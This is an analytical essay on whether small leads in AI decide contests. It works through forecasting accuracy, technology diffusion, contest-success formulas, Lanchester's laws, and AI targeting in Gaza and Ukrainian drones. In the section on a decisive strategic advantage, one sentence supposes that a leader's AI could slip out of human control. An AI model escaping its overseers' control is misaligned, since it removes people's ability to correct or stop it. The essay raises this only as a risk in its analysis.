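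The hardest case is an election whose winner sets out to weaken the press and the courts. Those institutions are supposed to supply the resilience, and the winner gains control over them. Narayanan does include protecting the foundations of democracy in his idea of resilience, and his slides describe society's preparations for catastrophic risks as "on track". He and Kapoor are less optimistic in their later reply to Thompson, where they call the American government's resilience policies underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. Even if resilience is the right defence, it offers little reassurance about the next contest when governments have yet to build it.

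### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions that bear on contests. They expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their reason is that forecasting differs from chess, in which a computer wins by calculating far more than a person can. Much of the error in a political forecast comes from chance, and they think that good human forecasters already come close to the limit this imposes. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower scores are better. If an event's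 true probability is p and the forecaster says q, then:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can remove the term p(1 − p), the irreducible error. If a candidate really has a 70 per cent chance of winning, this error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, has an expected score of 0.21. One who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, which is only slightly worse.

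The writer Scott Alexander replied that humans faced no evolutionary pressure to forecast as well as possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never considered human ability fixed by biology. Better polls and training improve human forecasts, and AI may help with both. They claim that trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information available.

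oliviahelens doubts that anyone can know how much of the remaining error is chance, and points out that human predictions of protein structures levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. That is a useful warning against mistaking a human limit for a natural one, although a protein's structure depends much less on chance events than an election does.

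Recent results count against the prediction but do not refute it. In 2026 the same blogger cited figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares language models with human forecasters. Models had passed the median member of the public but remained about 20 per cent behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. If the trend stays linear, models will match superforecasters by mid-2027. Even that would not prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, because they predicted only that AI would not meaningfully beat trained humans, and did not say how large a margin would count as meaningful.

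A difference in forecasting accuracy that is too small to matter in a tournament can still matter in a market. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins. A team that correctly puts her chances at 70 per cent buys 10,000 contracts at 65 cents each from a team that puts them at 60 per cent. On average, the buyers gain 5 cents per contract, or $500 in all, and the sellers lose the same amount, even though the two teams' expected Brier scores differ by only 0.01.

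If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, two well-trained teams would both put her chances close to 70 per cent, and a better model would give neither team much advantage. Their prediction would then support a conclusion about relative gains as well as human ability, because forecasting would have a performance ceiling near which a leader's advantage shrinks. But a tournament between AI and humans can't establish this on its own. Researchers would have to give comparable human teams models of different quality and measure how far apart their forecasts were.

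## The case that power comes from wide adoption, not from the best model

Narayanan and Kapoor take slow adoption as a reason to expect gradual change. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses it to explain why some countries overtake others. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about relative gains. Ding agrees with the realists that a country's rank matters and that new technology can change it, but he thinks the country that usually wins is the one that puts an invention to use in the most places, not the one with the best inventions.

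### Ding's diffusion theory

The book deals with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. They keep improving, have uses in many industries and usually need further inventions before an industry can profit from them. An older theory of how such technologies shift power holds that a country rises by dominating a few new and fast-growing industries, called leading sectors, where the first mover makes the largest profits. *Tomorrow’s Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reports Ding's view that adoption across many sectors drives long-run growth and determines which nations become prominent.

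Adoption takes time and skill. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give the example of the steam turbine, which arrived about a decade after the dynamo and was crucial to the spread of electric power in manufacturing. Fitting electric motors to looms, lathes and printing presses then required engineers who knew those trades. Ding calls the schools, training and standards that produce such people "skill infrastructure". He expects a country with competent engineers in every industry to gain more from a new technology than one with a few brilliant laboratories.

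A small calculation shows how a worse model can bring a larger gain. Suppose country A's best AI model raises output by 30 per cent wherever people use it, and country B's raises it by 20 per cent. Firms in A use AI for 10 per cent of their work, and firms in B use it for 40 per cent. The gains to the two economies are:

A: 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent

B: 0.20 × 0.40 = 8 per cent

Both countries have made an absolute gain, but B has gained on A. To match B through research alone, A would need a model that raised output by 80 per cent. Or A could keep its current model and use it for about 27 per cent of its work.

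Ding tests his theory on three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's rise in the first to iron machinery, which mechanised many trades, and to the country's large supply of mechanics, whereas the usual account largely credits cotton mills. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools but fewer people who could build and repair machines. Ding argues from this comparison that widespread practical skill mattered more than the best science.

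In the decades before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most scientific industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by a growing profession of mechanical engineers. He takes Germany's success in chemicals to show that a country can dominate a leading sector and still fall behind.

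Ding's last case is Japan, which took the lead in consumer electronics and in important types of semiconductor in the 1980s. Many Americans then expected its economy to pass theirs. He argues that the United States stayed ahead because computers spread more widely through its economy, helped by universities that trained large numbers of software engineers.

The Japanese case is the most informative because the leading-sector theory predicted the wrong result. Still, three cases aren't enough to separate the effect of skills from everything else that differed between the countries. Britain had cheap coal, the United States had a huge home market, and Japan's economy stalled in the 1990s after a financial bubble burst. Ding also uses statistical analysis, according to the Elliott School, where he teaches. This helps make up for the small number of cases, although the theory is still about whole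 economies.

Ding concludes that the United States is currently better placed than China to build the skills AI requires, and he told The Wire China that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race. Others who also emphasize adoption disagree about who is ahead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead, having deployed AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

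Part of the disagreement is about how to measure adoption. Ding looks for skilled people throughout the economy, while the Stimson Center counts systems that the Chinese government has pushed into particular sectors. Until someone settles which measure is better, a government that agrees adoption decides power may still not know whether it is ahead.

### Which technologies bring a relative gain

Ding and Dafoe's paper asks when a government should treat a technology as strategic. They propose a formula:

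strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is a technology's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or risk to the nation that a firm or military service does not consider when making a decision. Nationalization is the extent to which that benefit or risk falls on one nation and not on its rivals.

Because the factors multiply, a technology that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry need machine guns, but most states can easily build or buy them, so they need no special attention from the top of government. Fundamental medical research scores low on nationalization because rivals soon benefit from the results too. Ding and Dafoe add that such research may still deserve support for its absolute benefits. Their formula therefore measures how much a technology can improve a country's relative position, which may be very little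 even if the technology saves millions of lives.

They describe three forms of externality, which they call strategic logics, and AI has all of them:

| Logic | What firms and military services neglect | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Early leaders can build up advantages that keep others out | A platform such as Amazon uses its data to improve its models, which attract more users and more data |
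| Infrastructure | Benefits spread through the economy or the armed forces, and the investor captures only some of them | AI raises productivity in many industries that did not pay to develop it |
| Dependency | A rival could cut off an essential supply that has few substitutes | China needs foreign machines to make advanced chips, and American firms had about half the world market for them |

Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure logic the most important for AI and think dependency gets too much attention. Policies that serve one logic can damage another. If the United States stops selling chip-making machines to China, it may slow China's military progress, but American manufacturers lose sales, and European and Japanese competitors may pick up the customers.

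The cumulative logic allows for some lasting leads. Armies will probably struggle to stay ahead in uses that draw directly on open civilian research, such as recognising objects in reconnaissance images. Ding and Dafoe think an advantage may last longer where AI has to work inside a complex weapon system. They compare this to stealth fighters, which depend on knowledge that the American military has accumulated as an organisation. A rival can't get that knowledge by stealing blueprints or even by kidnapping engineers.

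### Doubts about a decisive strategic advantage

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the largest claim made for a lead in AI, that it could let one country dominate all the others. They describe AI as improving through numbered capability levels. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage seem to assume that at some level N the leader can dominate everyone, including a rival at level N − 1. But a one-level lead may never be enough. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

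This is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, though a single level might be enough in a narrower contest such as algorithmic trading.

The best model may not bring military dominance either, because military strength depends largely on how many important weapons, such as drones, a country has in service. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so a country whose AI designs an excellent drone may still lack the factories to make enough of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 paper in which Ding and Dafoe used the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. A very large lead in AI might make up for having too few drones by producing new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions, but a country would first have to gain such a lead.

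Rivals can also steal the leader's model by copying its trained weights. On a common five-level security scale, level 5 means a company can withstand the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes would raise the companies to level 4 or 5. A thief with the skill to run and improve the stolen model could wipe out much of the leader's advantage. Theft would do less to close a gap in adoption, because the thief's own army and industry would still have to learn to use the model.

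Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these considerations is conclusive. Security may improve, possibly with AI's help, and an intelligence explosion could carry the leader many levels ahead before anyone caught up. They reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This gives the leader a reason to fear rapid progress, but it doesn't show that a leader who kept control would fail to dominate.

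### Scharre's competition in adoption

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applies the adoption argument to armed forces. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said the United States and China were in an "adoption competition", not an AI arms race. Academics reserve the term "arms race" for rivalry that drives military spending above normal levels, and a Bloomberg estimate put AI at only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

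He said that if the leading American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, but the American military is at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier in adopting AI, "that one-year advantage means nothing".

His numbers need one more step. The AI that an army has in service is as old as its country's lag in research plus its own delay in adoption. If China's laboratories are one year behind, the sums look like this:

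| Adoption delay | Age of American military AI | Age of Chinese military AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years for both | 0 + 5 = 5 years | 1 + 5 = 6 years | United States, by one year |
| Five years for the US, three for China | 0 + 5 = 5 years | 1 + 3 = 4 years | China, by one year |
| Ten years for the US, five for China | 0 + 10 = 10 years | 1 + 5 = 6 years | China, by four years |

If two armies adopt AI equally slowly, a one-year lead in the laboratory still puts one army a year ahead of the other. Scharre is right that adoption matters more if the armies' delays differ by much more than a year, which is plausible when the delays are so long. He thinks it is unclear which country adopts better. He also thinks the United States has large advantages in computing power and talent, and accepts that algorithms could become a source of advantage if laboratories grew more secretive.

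Kahl and Mitre take a middle position in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counting at least five races between the two countries. They separate the race to innovate from the races to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. A country can therefore be ahead in one race and behind in another, and reaching the frontier first is not enough to win.

### Contests that end in days or need only a few people

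Ding's evidence covers decades. A country that takes fifty years to overtake its rival must avoid losing a war to that rival in the meantime, and growth figures can't show whether a brief technical lead could have decided such a war.

The result for countries A and B also changes when fewer people are involved. A fell behind because its firms used AI for so little of their work. Suppose instead that each country has a hacking unit of fifty people who use their country's best model for everything they do. Adoption is 100 per cent in both units, and A's gains 30 per cent while B's gains 20. Wider use of AI in B's factories and hospitals would not help its hackers in the short term.

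Scharre's account of cyberattacks supports this objection. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, writes in her summary that AI adoption will probably be fastest in cyberwarfare, because logistics don't constrain it as they do physical warfare. An attacker needs to find only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything, and many organisations fail to install available patches. Scharre adds that attackers may be more willing to release an AI system whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Slow adoption would then hurt defenders most. He does not think attackers will necessarily benefit overall, because software written by AI may have fewer flaws for them to exploit.

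Ding's side can reply that even a fight that lasts an hour may depend on years of preparation, and Ding and Dafoe's history of radar gives a good example. Germany had an early lead and more advanced sets than Britain, but the German navy did not share its radar work with the air force, and the country's leaders did not set up a proper link between radar units and fighter units. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected British bombers on their way to a raid, but no fighters went up to intercept them. Britain, by contrast, had quickly built its radar into an air defence system with standard reports on the number and heading of enemy aircraft.

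Radar shows that adoption can matter even when a contest is over in minutes. But Britain only had to reorganise its air defences, not its whole economy, so the case supports Scharre's argument about armies better than Ding's about nations. The wider economy matters again if a war lasts long enough for both sides to run out of weapons and have to build more.

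## How much a contest rewards a small advantage

A small edge matters much more in algorithmic trading than in a lawsuit, and people who disagree about how much a small lead in AI matters are often thinking of different contests. Economists describe the difference with a contest success function, a formula that turns the contestants' efforts or capabilities into their chances of winning.

### Tullock's formula

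The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, such as paying lobbyists to win a monopoly from the government. If two sides have capabilities x and y, the chance that the first side wins is

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly it rewards a small advantage. Equal sides each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the value of r. The table shows the chance of winning for a side that is 5 per cent stronger, and how much stronger a side would need to be to have a 90 per cent chance.

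| r | Chance of winning with a 5% edge | Edge needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 800% (nine times the rival's capability) |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 2.2% |

When the sides are nearly equal, each 1 per cent of advantage adds about r/4 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. That is about 0.25 points at r = 1 and 2.5 points at r = 10.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain r in terms of luck in *Contest Functions*. In their model, each side's performance is its capability multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. If the random factors follow a certain distribution, the chances of winning exactly match Tullock's formula. When r is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on luck. As r grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its advantage.

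If both sides stake everything they have and the winner takes it all, then at r = 1 each side ends up, on average, with what it started with. When r is above 1, the stronger side gains on average. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls these contests "rich-rewarding" and those with r below 1 "poor-rewarding".

When r is high, a small advantage is valuable only between sides that are already close. If a side with 80 units faces one with 100 and improves by 5 per cent, its chance of winning rises from 44 to 46 per cent at r = 1. At r = 50, its chance stays below 0.02 per cent.

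Capability here also means everything a side brings to the contest, not just its AI model. If AI does a fifth of a campaign's work, a model that is 5 per cent better makes the whole campaign only 1 per cent stronger. At r = 10, its chance of winning is then 52.5 per cent, rather than the 62 per cent it would be if the whole campaign were 5 per cent stronger.

### When both sides get better

Multiplying both capabilities by the same factor c changes nothing, because the factor cancels:

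(cx)^r / [(cx)^r + (cy)^r] = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Both candidates for mayor started at 1,000 replies a week. One reached 5,000 and the other 4,000, giving the first a 25 per cent edge. If replies were all that mattered, she would win 56 per cent of the time at r = 1 and 90 per cent at r = 10. If both had reached 5,000, each would still have had an even chance.

That cancellation depends on the assumption that only the ratio of the capabilities matters. The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed an alternative, in which the difference between them matters instead. As Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote it:

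p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k plays the part of r. The two forms react differently when AI improves both sides:

| Capabilities | Ratio form, r = 10 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 and 100 | 62% | 55% |
| Both multiplied by ten | 62% | 88% |
| 100 added to both | 56% | 55% |

In the difference form, a technology that makes everyone ten times as capable greatly helps whoever was slightly ahead. In the ratio form, a technology that gives everyone the same fixed boost helps whoever was behind.

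Hirshleifer had two objections to the ratio form. It implies that a side that commits nothing to the contest is certain to lose everything, although in real wars a country that surrenders often keeps something. It also puts the steepest gain before the sides are equal, whereas he thought an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The second matters little in very decisive contests, because at r = 10 the steepest gain comes at 98 per cent of the rival's strength. He expected the ratio form to suit open battlefields with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and exhausted victors.

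The choice affects how one interprets a lead in AI. In the earlier example of two developers, the gap stayed at 20 points while their scores rose from 10 and 30 to 50 and 70. If the difference matters, the larger developer's chances in a direct contest stay the same. If the ratio matters and r = 1, they fall from 75 per cent to 58 per cent. One can't tell from a benchmark score which is right, because it doesn't measure how points affect the chance of winning.

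Data on past contests may not settle it either. Jia and colleagues report that the main formulas are practically indistinguishable in real data, and researchers can rarely observe effort directly. Studies of war use troop numbers or casualties instead, which leave out morale and intelligence. Effort also changes with the score. Jia's estimates of these formulas from professional basketball exclude games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players. Any value of r for an AI contest is therefore likely to be an informed guess.

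Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that equal growth on both sides can first help the attacker and then the defender. For example, an attacker can easily walk around a wall that covers half a border. If both countries double their spending, the wall may cover the whole border, and the attacker's doubled army may still be unable to get through.

They expect the same pattern in the search for software flaws. As a simple illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability q of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100q(1 − q). That is 9 flaws when q is 10 per cent, 25 at 50 per cent, 9 at 90 per cent and only 1 at 99 per cent. If AI improves both sides' searches equally, software could therefore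 become more dangerous for some years and then safer.

### Lanchester's square law

The classic mathematical argument that a small military edge can be decisive dates from the First World War. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle between x units on one side and y on the other. Each unit on the first side destroys a enemy units per hour, and each unit on the second side destroys b. The two forces therefore shrink at these rates:

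dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = by/ax, or ax dx = by dy. Integrating both sides then gives

ax² − by² = constant

A force's strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because each extra unit both fires at the enemy and gives the enemy one more target to destroy. If the first side's strength is greater than the second's at the start, it stays greater, so the second side reaches zero first.

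If both sides start with 1,000 units and the first side's are 10 per cent more effective, then a = 1.1b. When the second side has nothing left, x² = 1,000² × (1 − 1/1.1), so x is about 302, and the first side has kept about 30 per cent of its force. Even a 1 per cent advantage would leave the winner with a tenth of its force. The advantage compounds because the side that loses units faster also loses firepower faster.

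Under the square law, a side's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A side with 500 units facing 1,000 therefore needs each unit to be more than four times as effective as the enemy's. A better AI model mostly raises effectiveness, while the number of units depends on factories. If the square law held, a country with excellent AI but few drones would be in a weak position, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspected.

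The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Lanchester also had a linear law for battles in which units can't concentrate their fire, such as a series of duels. Losses then depend on the product xy, and ax − by stays constant. Under the linear law, a 10 per cent advantage in effectiveness leaves the winner only 9 per cent of its force, and a side outnumbered two to one needs units twice as effective, rather than four times as effective as under the square law. Hwang (2009) sets out both laws in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*.

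In both models the stronger side always wins, so Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's equations as the extreme case of Tullock's formula in which r is infinite. But the winner can lose much of its army in beating one rival. If the strengths of 10, 9 and 9 in the earlier three-country example are army sizes, and all soldiers are equally effective, the strongest country beats its first rival under the square law and is left with √(100 − 81), or about 4.4. It would then lose to the other rival, which still has 9.

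The equations fit real battles poorly. An early study of Iwo Jima found a reasonable match between predicted and actual American casualties, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018), but later studies were less supportive. Simulations of battles in the Korean War came within 1 to 13 per cent of actual casualties, but only when the simulated units had to follow the tactics of the real ones. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on data the institute had compiled, none of which could establish the square law.

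Researchers have given particular attention to the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and the tank battle of Kursk in 1943 because daily records exist for both. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) tested both laws and a logarithmic one. No version with constant effectiveness fitted well, and with the right coefficients all three laws gave about the same result.

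The square law's weakest assumption is probably that units stay equally effective throughout a battle, since real units hide, retreat, run out of fuel and change tactics. Hwang cites the military analyst Stephen Biddle, who argues that the way armies use their forces can make superior numbers almost irrelevant. These tests mostly measured how losses accumulated, not how often the slightly stronger side won, so they don't show that small military advantages are worthless. But they do make the square law unsuitable for predicting what a 10 per cent better AI system would achieve in a war.

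### How repetition magnifies an edge

A contest can also become decisive even if no single clash is. For example, two sides might start with ten units each and fight in rounds. The winner of each round takes one unit from the loser, until one side has all twenty. The first side wins each round with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, however many units it holds.

Let P(i) be the first side's chance of taking everything when it holds i units. After the next round it will hold either one more or one fewer, so

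P(i) = pP(i + 1) + qP(i − 1)

Since P(0) = 0 and P(20) = 1, the solution for a side that starts with ten units is

P(10) = p^10 / (p^10 + q^10)

If p is 55 per cent, P(10) is about 88 per cent, so a modest advantage in each round becomes a large advantage overall. Tullock's formula with an exponent of 10 also gives P(10). If each round is a Tullock contest with r = 1, a war in which a side is defeated once it has lost n units has a decisiveness of n.

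Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, reaches a related result with a richer model. He treats a war as a tug-of-war of many battles, each won by the side that makes the greater effort, and finds that this structure gives a reason to use Tullock's formula for the war as a whole.

Repetition takes time, however. A side with a 5 per cent edge and r = 1 wins 51.2 per cent of rounds, which leads to these results:

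| Units each side can lose | Chance of taking everything | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1 |
| 10 | 62% | about 100 |
| 50 | 92% | about 1,700 |
| 100 | 99% | about 4,000 |

A trading firm can play 4,000 rounds in a day, so a tiny edge can pay off before any rival copies the program. Two armies that fought one battle a week would need more than thirty years to play 1,700 rounds, and by then the weaker side would surely have caught up. Repetition therefore makes a small lead in AI decisive only if enough rounds can be played before rivals catch up. The calculation also assumes that the loser keeps playing the same way, but a country that keeps losing would normally change its tactics, find allies or ask for peace terms.

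### Spending that cancels out

Tullock's formula also shows how much the contestants spend. Let two equally able sides compete for a prize worth V to each of them, and let x and y now stand for what they spend. The first side chooses x to maximise Vp − x. Its best choice is the point where one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected prize:

Vr x^(r−1) y^r / (x^r + y^r)² = 1

Because the sides are alike, x = y, and the equation reduces to x = rV/4. Together they spend rV/2, or r/2 of the prize. With a prize of 100, total spending is 25 at r = 0.5, 50 at r = 1 and 100 at r = 2. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the general result for any number of contestants, and the two-player version holds for r up to 2. Above that, the contestants' total spending still equals the whole prize on average.

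If both sides get AI tools that double the effect of every unit they spend, the factor of two cancels as before. Both spend the same as they did and each still has an even chance, so neither is better off. The lawyers in the earlier example, who both use AI to file twice as many motions, are in this position.

If the tools cost money, both sides end up worse off when both buy them, yet each still has a reason to buy. With r = 1, a prize of 100 and a tool that costs 5, each side expects to be left with 25 after its spending if neither buys the tool, and with 20 if both do. A side that buys it alone is left with about 39 and its rival with 11. Buying is the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Keohane's school used.

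Equal improvements can do more harm in Hirshleifer's difference form, where two sides may both spend nothing. In his example, the prize is 100 and k is 0.04. The first unit that either side spends raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither has a reason to start. If AI doubles the effect of spending on both sides, that first unit is worth 2, so both will spend even though neither has gained an edge.

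Some of this spending is useful. Voters learn something from a candidate's answers, and firms racing for a patent produce inventions. Jia and colleagues describe work showing that some research contests are mathematically the same as Tullock's, with spending on experiments as the effort. The formula includes only the contestants' gains and losses, so judging whether their contest is good for everyone else requires separate evidence.

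### What makes a small edge matter less

Luck lowers r directly, and a better AI model doesn't remove the chance events that sway an election or a battle. Some contests can also end in a draw, which Jia and colleagues allow for in a version of the formula. If a side must beat its rival by a clear margin to win anything, a small edge may produce only a stalemate.

The performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues described shrink the advantage itself. As the large developer in the earlier example loses its lead under the 45-point ceiling, its chance of winning a contest with r = 10 falls from 98 per cent to 76 per cent and then to 50 per cent, which is the chance for equal rivals however decisive the contest is.

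Adding contestants makes it much harder for a slight favourite to win. If one of ten contestants is 5 per cent stronger than each of the others, its chance of winning is 10 per cent at r = 1 and 15 per cent at r = 10. It is more likely than not to win only in extremely decisive contests, with a 56 per cent chance at r = 50. A crowded contest can still be wasteful. At r = 1, ten equal contestants together spend 90 per cent of the prize's value, compared with 50 per cent for two.

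The number of active contestants may also fall. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun study the difference form with many players who value the prize differently. They find that when luck matters a lot, at most one player makes any effort.

Countermeasures change the capabilities that enter the formula. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. By that rule, an attacker who is 5 per cent stronger is far from parity, and a high r makes its position worse. Rules can have a similar effect, since whoever runs a contest can handicap the favourite.

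In cyber conflict, defenders can use AI for work that currently overwhelms them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because they can slow down intruders who get into their networks. It warns that this advantage is far from guaranteed and depends on defenders keeping up as AI speeds the discovery of new flaws and methods of attack.

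## Evidence from war and cyber operations

A better AI system can change who wins a contest, or it can only make the winner faster or each success cheaper. The evidence from war and hacking is mostly about speed and cost, partly because armies keep their results secret and the clearest cyber results come from simulations.

### Why armies adopt AI quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside military AI, which Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, took up in March 2026. He argued that it is "abnormal" because the pressures that slow adoption elsewhere are weak in an army, or even speed it up. Doctors prefer methods they know because patients can sue a hospital whose new diagnostic tool makes mistakes, whereas a general who waits for proof that a tool works may face an enemy already using it. Sullivan holds that war rewards "even marginal operational advantages",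 especially in speed, precision and decision-making.

Sullivan's best evidence for this attitude is the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which describes adoption as a race in which "speed wins". The strategy requires the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned AI. It also allows the department to review the resources of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, instead of choosing one supplier. He thinks no business would tolerate losses on that scale.

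This evidence shows that American commanders believe a small edge matters, but not that they are right. It also seems to conflict with Scharre's estimate that the American military is years behind in adopting AI. Both could be true, since a military can give millions of staff a chatbot long before it changes how it fights.

Sullivan's second argument is that other people bear most of the consequences of armies' mistakes. Taxpayers lose money when weapons fail, and civilians can be harmed even when weapons work. Israel used AI systems called Lavender and Habsora (the "Gospel") to propose targets in Gaza, and the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase over a full year. The law of war allows a strike to harm civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders judge this one strike at a time. A thousand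 lawful strikes can therefore kill far more civilians than ten, even if every target is genuine.

The figures for Gaza count proposed targets but don't show how many were correct or what the strikes achieved. Sullivan calls the systems' real performance unknown and hotly debated. Israel was also already much stronger than Hamas, so AI could do little to improve its chances of winning a battle, even in a very decisive contest. AI clearly let Israel find targets faster and may have raised the number of civilians killed, but there is no good evidence that it changed the outcome.

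The third part of Sullivan's case is that secrecy makes such questions hard to answer. Judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal precedent, but outsiders may never find out that an army misidentified a target, and the people who ordered the strike have reasons to call it a success. Military researchers attribute about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, often by people who saw what they expected to see. An officer who reviews a hundred proposed targets a day could easily make the same error. But secrecy also weakens Sullivan's argument, because he can't show how much military advantage AI has brought.

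Ukraine's government-backed technology accelerator, Brave1, runs a programme called "Test in Ukraine", in which foreign companies try out weapons at the front and get combat data almost immediately. Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk that the weapons fail. The war has also produced some of the few published figures on how AI affects a weapon's performance.

### What AI added to Ukrainian drones

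An ordinary attack drone needs a radio link to its pilot, which an enemy can jam with radio noise. An unnamed Ukrainian official said in the summer of 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the camera image, and onboard software steers the drone on its final approach even if the signal is lost.

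The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, estimates in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. A hit rate can triple only if it starts at a third or less, and quadruple only if it starts at a quarter or less, so this estimate can't refer to the same drones as the official's, which started at 50 per cent. CSIS may be comparing AI with less skilled pilots, or with drones that faced heavier jamming.

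The way commanders assign AI-guided drones can also skew wartime comparisons. The hit rate will exaggerate the software's contribution if they give the drones to their best crews, and understate it if they save them for the best-defended targets. In late 2024 a company that makes targeting software told The Christian Science Monitor that heavy electronic warfare often prevented it from confirming strikes. It had delivered over 10,000 units and was certain of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets. The true number of tanks could be much higher, but the company is not a neutral source because it sells the software.

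Even so, the improvement is probably large. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who attacked what looked like a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away said his unit could not have hit it without the extra guidance. If AI raises the hit rate from 20 to 60 per cent, an army needs about 167 drones for 100 hits instead of 500.

How much this helps the whole army depends on how many of its drones have the software. If a share s of them does, and each of these is k times as likely to hit as an ordinary drone, total hits are multiplied by

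1 + s(k − 1)

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance, and that one analyst believed the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

| Share of drones with AI guidance | Total hits if k = 3 | Total hits if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% more | 1.5% more |
| 50% | 2 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| 100% | 3 times as many | 4 times as many |

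Breaking Defense expected the change to bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems too high. Its figures of 10,000 drones at 0.5 per cent and about a million at 50 per cent both imply a total of about two million drones, so hits would only slightly more than double.

AI has since spread to other kinds of drone. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. Ukraine has also put AI guidance into interceptors, which chase and destroy other drones. These interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times report reposted on a blog by JL (2026). The hit rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

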